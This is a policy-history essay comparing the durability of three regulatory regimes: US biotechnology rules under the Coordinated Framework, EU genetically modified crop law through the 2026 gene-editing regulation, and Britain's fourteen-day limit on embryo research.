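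The federal law requires companies to disclose "bioengineered" ingredients, but lets them do so with a code that shoppers scan with a phone. It also bars states from imposing different labels. USDA's rules, which became mandatory in 2022, left out many refined foods, such as sugar from modified beets, when tests could not detect altered DNA. Campaigners got a national disclosure requirement that the companies had resisted for years, though it was much weaker than they wanted, and the companies got a single rule and an end to state campaigns.

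None of this affected safety review. A demand for information is easier to satisfy than a demand for a ban, and Congress could meet it by adding a statute alongside the framework. By 2016 farmers were also growing engineered varieties on more than 90% of the country's corn, soybean and cotton land. Legislators of either party from most farm states would have opposed any serious attempt to remove those crops. Such opposition would be policy feedback much as Schattschneider described it.

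### The SECURE rule and its end

USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) spent years trying to modernize the department's 1987 rules. It proposed revisions in 2008 and 2017 and withdrew both, according to APHIS's *Revised Biotechnology Regulations (Previously SECURE Rule)*. Its third attempt, the SECURE rule of May 2020, took effect but did not last.

The reasons for revising the rules were strong. APHIS (2020) pointed out in the new rule that newer techniques could produce a risky plant without using a plant pest, so the old rules would not cover it. In 2011, USDA had found that it had no power over a lawn grass engineered to survive weedkiller, because its developer had used no plant-pest DNA. In 2016 it said the same of a mushroom that scientists had edited to brown more slowly, using CRISPR, a tool for making precise changes to DNA. The old rules also covered harmless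 plants merely because *Agrobacterium* had carried the gene.

SECURE exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, such as a single deletion in the plant's own DNA. APHIS would review other plants and regulate only those whose new trait could plausibly increase plant-pest risk. These reviews took about 41 days on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered and edited plants would now "escape any oversight". Grain traders worried that if developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt, foreign buyers might not know what was in a shipment and might refuse it.

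Farm and environmental groups sued over the SECURE rule, which the Trump administration had written and the Biden administration defended in court. On December 2, 2024, a federal judge in California vacated the whole rule. *APHIS Amends Regulations to Conform to Vacatur of SECURE Rule* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025) describes the two main problems the judge found. USDA had not adequately explained why it declined to use the power over noxious weeds that Congress gave it in 2000, and it had not justified the exemptions for plants that breeders could have produced. The old rules came back into force, so in 2025 American regulators were again asking whether a developer had used a plant pest, though the decision didn't require USDA to judge plants by method permanently.

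USDA has since tried to recover some of the lost speed. In July 2025 APHIS announced that it would end its review of a plant once it found the plant was not a pest, because it would then have no jurisdiction. It also stopped doing environmental analyses for these decisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *USDA Seeks Comments on a Future Regulatory Framework for Modified Organisms*. This is a modest case of conversion, since the agency now reads the restored rules as requiring less.

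On May 15, 2026, USDA asked the public eight broad questions about what should come next. It asked whether engineered organisms pose different plant-pest risks from conventional ones, and whether it could regulate them under its general plant-pest rules and drop its separate biotechnology rules. This change would finally put the 1986 principle into practice at USDA, though perhaps with much less oversight than critics want.

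A narrower change was already under way. On June 8, a week before the comment period closed, the White House budget office received an interim final rule from APHIS (Chemical Facility Security News, *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB*, 2026). Such a rule can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. This one would exempt plants and microbes that EPA already regulates, as well as products that USDA had previously cleared. At present a company needs a new petition each time it inserts a gene, even if USDA has already cleared the same gene in the same crop.

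There is no sign that USDA had published the rule by early December 2026. On November 9 it was still asking for comments on an individual petition for a caterpillar-resistant Pioneer corn under the old system (Bergeson (2026), in *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*). An interim rule would risk another lawsuit, because an agency needs a good reason to skip the usual comment period.

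### Durability or drift?

Some of the framework's strongest critics today also support it. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, found that the companies and researchers it consulted overwhelmingly backed the framework. But NSCEB's January 2026 paper, *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, also concludes that the framework "has not kept pace with scientific advances". Reviews often depend on how a developer made a product, familiar products get as much scrutiny as new ones, and some products have no obvious regulator.

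The commission's best example is a mosquito engineered so that only its male offspring, which don't bite, survive. Its developer applied to USDA for a field trial in 2010. USDA passed the case to FDA in 2011, and it later went to EPA, which oversaw field trials from 2021 to 2024. After fifteen years the mosquito still had no American approval, though Brazil had approved it in nine. By contrast, the three agencies cleared a virus-resistant papaya in about two years in the 1990s, and it saved much of Hawaii's crop. The commission picked both cases to make its point, and an insect that spreads through the wild deserves more caution than a fruit tree. But a good part of the mosquito's delay came from deciding which agency was in charge, and that did not make anyone safer.

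Much of this is drift, because Congress has not passed a general biotechnology statute and USDA's old trigger makes less sense each year as scientists use *Agrobacterium* less and gene editing more. Reviews based on method are better described as a flaw that USDA built into its rules in 1987 and that new techniques have made worse. The NSCEB instead describes them as a deviation from the framework's original premise.

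Despite this drift, the framework's main effect has lasted. As intended in 1986, engineered products still reach the market under existing laws, through three agencies that predate the framework, without a special licensing system for genetic engineering. EPA and FDA have adapted reasonably well, for instance by issuing new rules or guidance on gene-edited plants in 2023 and 2024. The reforms that supporters want would mostly preserve the arrangement. A bipartisan bill from April 2025, which the commission favors, would create a White House office to coordinate the agencies, much as the failed committee of the 1980s was meant to do.

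The Coordinated Framework is a White House policy that a president could easily withdraw, yet it has survived six changes of party in the presidency since 1986. Presidents reversed each other on federal money for embryonic stem cell research, but Trump in 2019 and Biden in 2022 both ordered agencies to modernize biotechnology regulation within the framework. Withdrawing it would accomplish little, however, because the pesticide, food and plant-pest laws and the agencies' own rules would still apply. This protects the framework more than its legal form suggests, but it also makes the framework's survival somewhat weaker evidence of active support.

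Unlike Section 230, which stalemate helped preserve, the Coordinated Framework lasted partly because the parties did not split over it. Both liked the biotechnology industry, farmers depended on its seeds, and the public mainly wanted a label, which Congress could add separately. The framework is best classed as *kept and added to*. Someone who cares most about judging products rather than the methods used to make them could reasonably call it a disappointment, because USDA has hardly ever regulated that way except during the few years when the SECURE rule was in force.

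## Genetically modified crops in the European Union: an early directive replaced

The European Community wrote its first law on releasing genetically modified organisms four years after the American framework. The Americans meant to base the need for review on the product, but the European law based it on the method used to make the product. A company that spliced a gene into maize needed permission to plant or sell it, while a breeder who got the same trait by crossing plants did not.

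### How a crop won approval under Directive 90/220

The Commission's environment department supervised the drafting of the directive, according to *Biosafety worldwide*, a history from Belgium's biosafety service (Biosafety.be). The Commission published a proposal in May 1988 after two years of internal work. Biotechnology companies and many applied scientists lobbied unsuccessfully against a law aimed at genetic modification as a technique. Ministers adopted the directive on April 23, 1990. The motive was partly commercial, because the Community wanted a single market by 1993 and differing national rules would have obstructed trade. In most countries, few voters followed the process.

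The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) covered any organism whose genes had been altered in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination. It exempted *mutagenesis*, in which breeders damage seeds with radiation or chemicals and look for useful mutants. Breeders had done this for decades, and the Council justified the exemptions in the preamble by citing "a long safety record". Nobody could edit a chosen gene precisely in 1990, so the exemption attracted little interest.

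A company that wanted to sell a modified crop applied to the authority in one country. That authority had 90 days to reject the application or send it to the Commission with a favorable opinion. The other governments then had 60 days to object and give their reasons. If none did, the first country gave its consent and the company could sell the crop throughout the Community.

If a government objected and the authorities could not agree, the Commission drafted a decision and put it to a committee of national officials. The draft needed a qualified majority, a large majority in which big countries had more votes than small ones. If it fell short, it went to the national ministers in the Council, who could approve it by a qualified majority but reject it only unanimously. If they did neither within three months, the Commission adopted the draft.

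A single supportive government could therefore keep an application from failing even if all the others opposed it. If the product was approved, the directive gave countries that had opposed it one remedy, which was to ban it provisionally if they had "justifiable reasons" to think it was risky. The Commission and the other governments would then decide whether the ban could stay.

The European Commission's *Report on the Review of Directive 90/220/EEC* (1996) counted 747 field trials and 16 applications to sell products since 1991. No product had passed without an objection, although that was meant to be the ordinary route. National authorities repeated each other's assessments using different criteria. The Commission proposed lighter procedures for low-risk products, but it published the report at a very bad time, on December 10, 1996.

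### From mad cows to "mad soya"

The system broke down over Bt176, a maize that makes its own insecticide. The maize also carried a gene for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin, which was of no use to the plant but had helped scientists in the laboratory. Its maker, Ciba-Geigy, soon to become part of Novartis, applied in France in November 1994. France was an obvious choice. *Swings and roundabouts*, a study of French policy (Marris, 2000), found that the country had hosted over 30% of the EU's field trials and handled nine of the first 15 commercial applications. The French authorities backed the maize in March 1995, and seven governments objected.

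In March 1996, the British health minister announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people. British officials had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe.

In April the committee of national officials voted on Bt176. BioCentury's *'Mad Cow' fallout hits corn* (1996) reported that a simple majority supported it, which was not enough. When environment ministers voted in late June, only France was in favor, with 13 countries against and one abstaining. The two votes are not directly comparable, because ministers are more exposed to public opinion than officials are. But BSE is the most likely reason for such a large change in two months.

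The Commission could have approved the maize at that point. It hesitated and asked three scientific committees whether there was evidence of a health risk, according to European Sources Online. The committees found none.

Meanwhile, the first modified food arrived in November 1996, when shipments of Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soy began landing from the United States. The Commission had approved the imports that April with little public reaction. Greenpeace launched a campaign across Europe, and activists blockaded ships and warehouses in French ports. Their main complaint was that nobody had asked consumers. The soy came without labels, and Greenpeace said it would end up in 60% of processed foods. The newspaper *Libération* warned readers on its front page to beware of "mad soya".

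On December 18 the Commission approved Bt176 maize, while ships full of American maize waited to unload. The decision was lawful because the ministers had not rejected the maize unanimously, but it did serious political damage. In April 1997 the European Parliament condemned it by 407 votes to 2, complaining that commercial pressure had come before health and the environment.

Scientists found the comparison with BSE exasperating, because a modified plant has nothing biologically in common with an infected cow. Marris thinks they misunderstood it. In focus groups in several countries, people used BSE as an example of how institutions behave. They had learned from it that experts can't foresee every harm, that economic interests take priority when the facts are uncertain, and that governments act late. These are reasonable lessons from BSE, though they can't be used to determine whether a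 particular maize is dangerous.

Austria banned Bt176 in February 1997, and Luxembourg and Italy soon followed. The French government approved its sale on February 4 but announced on February 12 that French farmers could not grow it, so the maize could be imported and eaten in France but not planted. A new government allowed planting that November, and France's highest administrative court suspended the permission in September 1998. Marris argues that these reversals caused much of the French controversy. They surely made it worse, but Britain had an equally fierce controversy under a government that steadily favored the technology.

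Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, recorded a fall in support for genetically modified food between 1996 and 1999. In 1996, about half of those with an opinion in Britain and Greece supported it. By 1999, support had fallen to a little over a third in Britain and about a fifth in Greece. In France it fell from over 40% to under 30%. Austrians had been hostile from the start.

Retailers evidently thought their customers cared a lot about modified ingredients. Marks & Spencer banned them in March 1999, and Sainsbury, Safeway and Tesco did the same, according to *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling*. Supermarkets could do this without a qualified majority vote by member states. Once the big chains refused modified ingredients, legal approval was worth much less to a food company.

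### A halt that no one enacted

At a meeting of environment ministers on June 24 and 25, 1999, France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would suspend new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. Together they held 30 of the Council's 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block a qualified majority.

That alone should not have stopped approvals. The Commission had approved Bt176 over the opposition of 13 governments and could legally have approved other crops the same way. It chose not to, so approvals halted without any legal act. European officials later denied to a trade panel that the halt had ever existed.

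The EU approved no new genetically modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004. The trade panel counted this gap from June 1999 to August 2003, and ended it there only because that was when the panel was created.

At the same meeting, ministers also agreed on the outline of a new directive, which was much stricter than the old law. The British environment minister Michael Meacher told Parliament that its terms included assessment of indirect and delayed effects, monitoring after a product went on sale, fuller labels, and approvals that would expire after at most ten years (Hansard, 1999). The Commission had begun its review intending to make approval easier, and had sent governments its *Proposal for a European Parliament and Council Directive amending Directive 90/220/EEC* (1998) fourteen months after approving Bt176. Ministers left lighter procedures for low-risk products, the review's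 original purpose, for the Commission to reconsider in 2003.

### What replaced it

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) repealed the 1990 directive from October 2002. It kept the old structure, in which the method used to make an organism triggered case-by-case approval, and added the stricter terms from 1999, public registers and public consultation.

Two regulations followed in 2003. One moved food and animal feed into a central procedure, with risk assessment by the new European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). It also covered products such as refined oil, even when no modified DNA remains in them. The other required companies to pass on records so that officials could trace modified material from farm to shop. Modified feed needs a label, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate it do not. This exemption is large, because Europe imports tens of millions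 of tonnes of soy a year for its livestock, most of it modified. European shoppers therefore eat animals raised on modified feed, even though they mostly avoid food labelled as modified.

Member states still disagreed under the new laws. In the first test, over an insect-resistant sweet corn called Bt-11, six countries voted for approval, six voted against and three abstained, according to CORDIS's *Member States fail to agree on new GM authorisation*. The ministers deadlocked too, and in May 2004 the Commission approved the corn on its own, as it had approved Bt176. It has made most later approvals of modified food and feed the same way.

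Under the 1990 rules, ministers could reject a Commission proposal only unanimously, so one dissenting country could prevent a rejection. The new rules, however, required only a qualified majority. In June 2005 the Commission asked ministers to lift eight bans or restrictions that Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg had placed on approved products. EFSA had found nothing in the countries' evidence that altered the original safety assessments. The ministers voted down all eight proposals, the first time they had reached a qualified majority against the Commission on this subject, according to the European Commission's *GMOs* (2005).

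The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its panel ruled in September 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delays", including for 24 of the 27 products the three countries had listed. The panel also found that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments (WTO 2006). But it rejected most of the other claims, and it did not decide whether modified food was safe or whether Europe could require approval before sale. By then the EU had replaced the old law and resumed approvals, so the ruling mainly concerned past delays, although national bans continued.

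In 2015 the EU stopped fighting the bans and adopted a directive that let any country forbid the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen countries, and regions of two more, soon did. Escajedo San-Epifanio, Filibi and colleagues (2023), in *Possible EU futures for CRISPR-edited plants*, point out that this is unusual in the history of European integration. Common rules usually start loose and become more uniform, but here the EU centralized the scientific assessment while giving national governments steadily more freedom to ignore it. The Parliament refused to extend the same right to imported food and feed, a change that would have split the single market and cut off soy imports.

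As a result, European farmers grow very few genetically modified crops. The EU has approved only one new crop for planting under the 2001 directive, a starch potato called Amflora, in 2010. BASF withdrew it for lack of buyers, and a court annulled the approval in 2013, according to *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing*. Farmers in Spain and Portugal still grow an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* reports that this maize came to cover about a third of Spain's maize land, so at least some European farmers wanted the technology when their government allowed it.

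### Gene editing and the 2026 regulation

The 2001 directive had copied the exemption for mutagenesis. By the 2010s scientists could use CRISPR to change a few chosen letters of a plant's DNA without adding a gene from another species. This is mutagenesis in the ordinary sense, and it is much more precise than using radiation. A French farmers' union and other groups argued in court that the exemption should not cover such edits.

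In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the 2001 directive's exemption for mutagenesis did not apply to methods that had appeared, or mostly developed, since the directive was adopted. A law designed for gene splicing therefore covered gene editing, a technique legislators had not known about. Many biologists found the ruling absurd because it regulated a plant with one deliberate mutation but left a plant with thousands of random mutations exempt. It was still quite a defensible reading of the text, because legislators had justified the exemption by long experience with the exempt methods, and there was no such experience with gene editing.

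The Commission concluded in 2021 that the law did not suit such plants. One difficulty was enforcement, because a laboratory often can't tell an edited plant from one that mutated naturally. The Commission proposed a separate law in July 2023, and the Parliament gave final approval on June 17, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories:

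| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that nature or conventional breeding could also have produced | All other plants that the regulation covers |
| Before sale | Officials verify that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and approval, with some adjustments |
| Labels | On seed only | On products too |
| National bans on growing | Not under the 2015 right | Allowed |

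In a Category 1 plant, a developer may delete any amount of DNA but may insert or substitute at most 20 letters at a time, with no more than three such changes in any stretch that codes for a protein. Longer insertions must come from plants that breeders could already cross with the crop. A plant may have at most 20 changes for each set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, which has six sets, may have 120. Plants edited to tolerate weedkiller or to make a known insecticide always go into Category 2. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

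The change is only partly a switch to the American approach, though AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* presents it as one. A breeder who produces weedkiller tolerance by conventional mutagenesis is still exempt from the law, but one who produces the same tolerance by gene editing needs approval. Plants with genes from species they can't cross with, the kind that caused the trouble in 1996, stay under the 2001 directive.

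Laboratories can't always detect an edit. The campaign group SAFE complained that the regulation creates "invisible and undetectable" plants and argued that this makes labels more necessary, while the Commission treats it as a reason not to regulate the plants separately. Labels could work without a laboratory test, since organic labels also depend on paperwork and work tolerably well. The better argument for Category 1 is that two plants with the same DNA carry the same risk, however the DNA was changed. Opponents also lost on the separate question of whether shoppers have a right to know.

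Opponents lost partly because of procedure. In 2024 the Parliament had demanded consumer labels and a ban on patents for these plants, but negotiators later dropped both. To amend the final text at its second reading, opponents needed a majority of all 720 members, rather than just the 663 present. *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (Meunier, 2026), a critical account, reports that some amendments failed narrowly.

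The regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but will not apply until July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission, which must first write the detailed rules. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old law. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) called the regulation the most radical change to Europe's rules on genetically modified organisms in three decades.

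### Why Europe and America parted

Three well-known books offer different explanations for the difference between America and Europe. David Vogel, in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), points out that America had the stricter rules on many risks until about 1990, after which Europe overtook it. He attributes this to public alarm, politicians' willingness to respond to it, and changes in how officials judged risks. Scandals such as BSE made European voters demand protection, while American politicians grew more suspicious of regulation. Sheila Jasanoff, in *Designs on Nature* (2005), emphasizes political culture, especially how citizens of each country decide whether to believe official knowledge. Americans came to see biotechnology as a source of products, while Europeans were more inclined to see it as a process that needed watching. Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer, in *When Cooperation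 Fails* (2009), attribute the difference to a combination of interest groups, institutions, culture and chance events, and stress that early choices were hard to reverse.

Vogel's account fits the years from 1996 to 1999 best. It fits earlier events less well, since seven governments objected to Bt176 a year before the BSE announcement. Jasanoff can explain why Europe chose to regulate the method in 1990, when hardly anyone was alarmed. But France went from being the technology's strongest supporter in the Council in 1996 to leading the halt in 1999, and its political culture can't have changed much in those three years. Jasanoff was also one of five academics who submitted an *Amicus Curiae Brief* (Busch, Grove-White and colleagues, 2004) to the WTO panel in the trade dispute.

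Pollack and Shaffer's mixed explanation is less elegant but seems closest to the truth, and within it timing deserves more weight than it usually gets. American farmers began planting modified crops widely in 1996, and by the StarLink scare in 2000 they were growing modified varieties on more than half the country's soybean land. In Europe the scare came before widespread planting. Hardly any European farmer had planted Bt176 when governments started banning it, so the bans hurt few people. Institutions also mattered, because an unhappy European government could object to a crop, ban it at home and help block the next one, while an American state had no comparable say over federal approvals.

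### Outcomes: replaced, then kept and added to

The 1990 directive counts as *replaced* because the single market it was mainly meant to create, in which a crop approved once could be sold and grown throughout the EU, had collapsed by 1999. One could argue that Europe merely amended the directive, since the 2001 law kept many of its provisions. The directive had applied for about seven years when approvals stopped.

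The 2001 directive that replaced it has lasted much longer, although it was passed amid the kind of public anger that is supposed to produce hasty laws. By the time the exemptions start in 2028, it will have governed modified crops for almost 26 years. It stayed in force despite an adverse trade ruling, repeated findings by EFSA that particular crops were safe, and a Commission that often wanted faster approvals. The countries that could block approval of a crop could usually block reform of the directive too. The directive also gained supporters, including organic farmers and retailers who sell food as free of modified ingredients, so policy feedback can help preserve laws passed amid public anger as well as those passed with little public attention.

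Reform succeeded in 2026 only where the public had not made up its mind. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, about a fifth of Europeans had heard of gene editing in food, while well over half had heard of genetically modified ingredients. Politicians could therefore treat the two as separate subjects. The Patriots, a nationalist group in the Parliament, backed the new regulation but insisted that they "remain opposed" to genetically modified organisms. No proposal to deregulate the older kind of modified crop had any chance of passing.

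The 2001 directive is therefore *kept and added to*, for now. If most new crops after 2028 are edited plants in Category 1, the directive will still be in force but will govern a shrinking part of plant breeding, and "narrowed in practice" will describe it more accurately.

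## Embryo research in Britain: the fourteen-day limit

Since 1990, British law has let scientists study a human embryo in the laboratory for up to fourteen days. Parliament passed this rule after six years of public argument, so the rule faced its strongest opposition before it became law, unlike the American framework for biotechnology or Europe's first directive on genetically modified crops.

The argument began in 1978, when Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born in Oldham. In IVF, doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. The technique also gave scientists living human embryos to study, and no British law regulated such research.

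### The Warnock Committee

In 1982 Margaret Thatcher's government asked Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry. Asilomar had been almost entirely a meeting of scientists, but the inquiry's sixteen members also included legal experts, a social worker and a theologian, according to The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*. They took evidence from about 300 experts and organizations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*.

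In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, the sociologist Sarah Franklin (2019) used the committee's files to reconstruct its decision. By November 1983, 284 people had written to the committee to object to experiments on embryos, while only eight had written in favor of IVF.

Anne McLaren, the committee's most senior scientist, gave the others a biological reason to stop research at about two weeks. In the first days after fertilization, most of an embryo's cells are developing into the placenta and membranes, and only a small group will form the body. Around the fifteenth day a faint line, the *primitive streak*, appears in that group. Until then the embryo can still split into twins or fail to form a body, so it is hard to call it one particular person.

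The committee knew this argument had a weakness. Its report conceded that development is continuous and that no stage is more important than another. Opponents later quoted this passage in Parliament. The committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, told Franklin that the justification for fourteen days was "a bit tortuous".

Warnock also preferred a limit of fourteen days because anyone can count them on a calendar. She thought people would dispute a purely biological landmark, since another scientist could propose a better one or claim that a particular embryo was developing late. Privately she saw no objection to research at any stage, but she recognized that the public would probably not accept it without a firm limit.

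The committee reported in 1984. Three members opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos specially for it.

### From a near ban to a free vote

For a while the compromise looked likely to fail. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister and then a Northern Ireland MP, introduced a bill to ban embryo research. It would also have required doctors to get a minister's permission for each woman they treated with IVF, as Thatcher (1985) explained in a letter to constituents. In February 1985 the House of Commons backed the bill at its second reading by 238 votes to 66. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) judged the vote had "probably destroyed" the report's chance of becoming the basis of a law.

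Powell's bill then ran out of time. It was a private member's bill, and the Commons gave such bills only a few hours on certain Fridays. On June 7 a supporter planned to ask for unlimited time, but opponents used up most of the day with petitions and a long debate about a by-election. According to Hansard, the supporter began at 2:15 p.m., 15 minutes before the House normally stopped such business. In 1986 the Commons voted by 229 to 129 to let another member introduce a similar bill, which also failed to become law.

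Scientists and patients used the delay well. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists created a voluntary licensing authority, which inspected clinics and showed roughly how one set up by law would work. A new campaign group, Progress, brought together 41 organizations, many of them medical charities. It asked MPs to consider infertile couples and families with inherited diseases, as well as embryos.

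Some scientists also began to call an embryo younger than fourteen days a "pre-embryo". Ken Hargreaves, who introduced the 1986 bill, called this a "Humpty Dumpty word" and quoted a member of Warnock's committee who said the committee had never used it. The committee may not have used that exact word, but Franklin found the phrase "pre-embryonic period" in a committee paper from the autumn of 1983, so scientists didn't invent the distinction afterwards to win votes.

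On April 19, 1990, a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London reported the first pregnancies after genetic testing of embryos. The doctors had identified the female embryos and implanted only those, so that couples could avoid diseases that mainly affect boys. The Commons voted on embryo research four days later.

The government had promised a *free vote*, in which parties don't tell their members how to vote, so it drafted one clause in two opposite versions, one allowing research and one forbidding it. In February the House of Lords voted 234 to 80 to allow research. On April 23 the Commons rejected a ban by 364 to 193 and then approved the clause by 362 to 189, according to Hansard. Thatcher and the Labour leader, Neil Kinnock, voted for research, while Ian Paisley and John Hume, who led rival parties in Northern Ireland, voted against it.

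### What the 1990 act does

Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, scientists must stop growing a human embryo when the primitive streak appears or after fourteen days, whichever comes first. Going past the limit is a crime that carries up to ten years in prison. Even within the limit, every project needs a license from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which must be satisfied that the work requires human embryos and serves a purpose listed in the law. The original list covered infertility, miscarriage, contraception, inherited disease and the detection of genetic abnormalities. Doctors and embryo researchers can't chair the authority and must hold fewer than half of its seats.

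Ministers can add to the list of purposes by regulation, which both Houses must approve but can't amend. Only a new act can change the fourteen-day limit. This made the details fairly easy to correct, as Collingridge recommended, but the limit itself hard to change.

The act restricted what scientists could legally do. In 1990, before it passed, the health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, reminded MPs that researchers were free to do any experiment they wished on an embryo. Most scientists supported the act anyway, because the likely alternative was a ban.

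### Cloning, hybrids and mitochondrial donation

The birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996 raised the possibility of cloning human embryos. A scientist would put the nucleus of a patient's cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed, let the resulting embryo grow for a few days and extract stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue. The list of permitted research purposes did not cover most diseases, so ministers asked Parliament to extend it. The Commons agreed in December 2000 on another free vote.

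The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, then found a gap in the act. The 1990 text defined an embryo as the result of fertilization, but cloning creates an embryo without fertilization. In November 2001 a judge agreed that the act did not apply, which left human cloning unregulated. Within three weeks, Parliament banned the birth of cloned babies. Higher courts later reversed the ruling, reasoning that Parliament had meant to regulate all living human embryos outside the body. Without that broad reading, more embryos would have fallen outside the act as scientists found new ways to make them.

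In 2008 Parliament revised the whole act. The fiercest dispute was over embryos made by putting human DNA into animal eggs, which scientists wanted because women donate few eggs for research. Gordon Brown at first expected Labour MPs to support the bill, but he allowed them a free vote on this issue and other sensitive parts of the bill after Catholic ministers objected. Parliament permitted these embryos under the same fourteen-day limit. Little research followed, partly because scientists had found a way to make similar stem cells from skin.

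The 2008 act also let ministers permit a treatment later known as mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry a little DNA of their own, and a child inherits them from the mother. If hers are faulty, doctors can combine the parents' main DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria. Parliament approved the treatment in 2015.

| Year | Question before the Commons | Permissive side | Restrictive side |
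|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Powell's bill to ban embryo research | 66 | 238 |
| 1986 | Leave to introduce a second such bill | 129 | 229 |
| 1990 | Amendment to ban embryo research | 364 | 193 |
| 2000 | Research on stem cells and serious disease | 366 | 174 |
| 2008 | Amendment to ban human-animal embryos | 336 | 176 |
| 2015 | Mitochondrial donation | 382 | 128 |

The permissive side gained nearly 300 votes between 1985 and 1990, but the restrictive side lost only 45. Most of the change therefore came from MPs who had not voted in 1985 or who entered Parliament later. About forty MPs did change their minds, including Douglas Hurd, the foreign secretary. They had supported the 1986 bill but voted for research in 1990. The balance then hardly changed for eighteen years, with about two-thirds of those voting taking the permissive side each time.

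The political scientists Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, whom Franklin quotes, write that none of these extensions caused the uproar or deadlock seen in Germany and the United States. This slightly understates the uproar, since in 2008 a Scottish cardinal compared the human-animal embryos to Frankenstein's work. But they are right about deadlock, because the opponents lost a vote and the law took effect.

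### Pressure for a longer limit

For its first 26 years, the limit stopped almost no research. Embryos survived in the laboratory for at most five or six days, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept them alive for twelve or thirteen days, and scientists now destroy some embryos because the law requires it.

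Supporters of a longer limit argue that many miscarriages and birth defects originate in the third and fourth weeks, which scientists can hardly observe. In November 2024 the HFEA's board backed a 28-day limit, Progress Educational Trust reported. In *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson acknowledges that some opponents reject all embryo research and others want scientists to learn more from the first fourteen days before asking for a longer period.

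On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent body that advises on medical ethics, recommended a limit of 30 days. The longer limit would let scientists watch the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Anyone working past day 14 would have to justify a specific end date, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the license.

Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction* to the report. She pointed out that scientists accepted the limit when it didn't restrict their work and asked for a longer one once it did, and that the public hears about the benefits mainly from scientists, who stand to gain. This criticism of the campaign is fair, but it applies less well to the original committee. The committee's papers warned against a limit based on how long embryos could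 survive, because a technical advance would soon overturn it. However, the argument from twinning and individuality does not support a 30-day limit, so anyone who favors extension needs a different reason for stopping there.

Evidence about public opinion is mixed. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, cites overwhelming opposition in the HFEA's 2023 consultation, but people chose whether to respond. Nuffield's citizens' summit is better evidence because its members were broadly representative of the population, though there were only about 110 of them.

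In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that there was no time to reform the act in the current session of Parliament, according to Hansard. Ruth Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, suggested letting ministers extend the limit by regulation, which would avoid reopening the rest of the act. Reopening it is politically risky because MPs used both the 1990 and the 2008 bills to force votes on abortion. HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for the June debate, didn't mention the limit and focused on patient safety, online clinics and the power to fine.

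Scientists may partly get around the limit in the meantime. They can now use stem cells to build *embryo models*, which imitate early development without an egg or sperm. These fall outside the act, and only a voluntary code from 2024 covers them, according to a June briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. If the models become very realistic, the limit could lose much of its effect even if the law stays the same.

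### The American fight over money

An American government board proposed a fourteen-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock's committee reported, but Congress never made it law (Baker Institute, 2022). American politicians instead fought over who should pay for the research. Since 1996 Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to each year's spending law, barring the federal health department from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. Private laboratories face no federal time limit, though scientists generally treat fourteen days as a guide.

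In 1998 scientists used private money to extract stem cells from human embryos. In a case of conversion, the health department's lawyers concluded the next year that the cells were not themselves embryos, so the government could fund work on them as long as someone else paid for the extraction. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited funding to cell lines that already existed. Congress twice passed bills to loosen this policy, and he vetoed both. Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009. A judge briefly stopped the funding in 2010, but an appeals court let it continue, deferring under *Chevron* to the government's reading of the rider.

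The American stem cell policy, which depended on the president, counts as *reversed back and forth*. The rider has stayed in place through yearly renewal, which was easy for Congress because it only had to repeat a sentence in a bill it needed to pass anyway.

### Did the early argument make the British rule last?

Franklin credits the rule's success to a long public debate and to strict limits that people could understand. The number stayed at fourteen, at least until 2016, more because the limit hindered little research. Since then, a lack of parliamentary time has probably protected it more than active support has.

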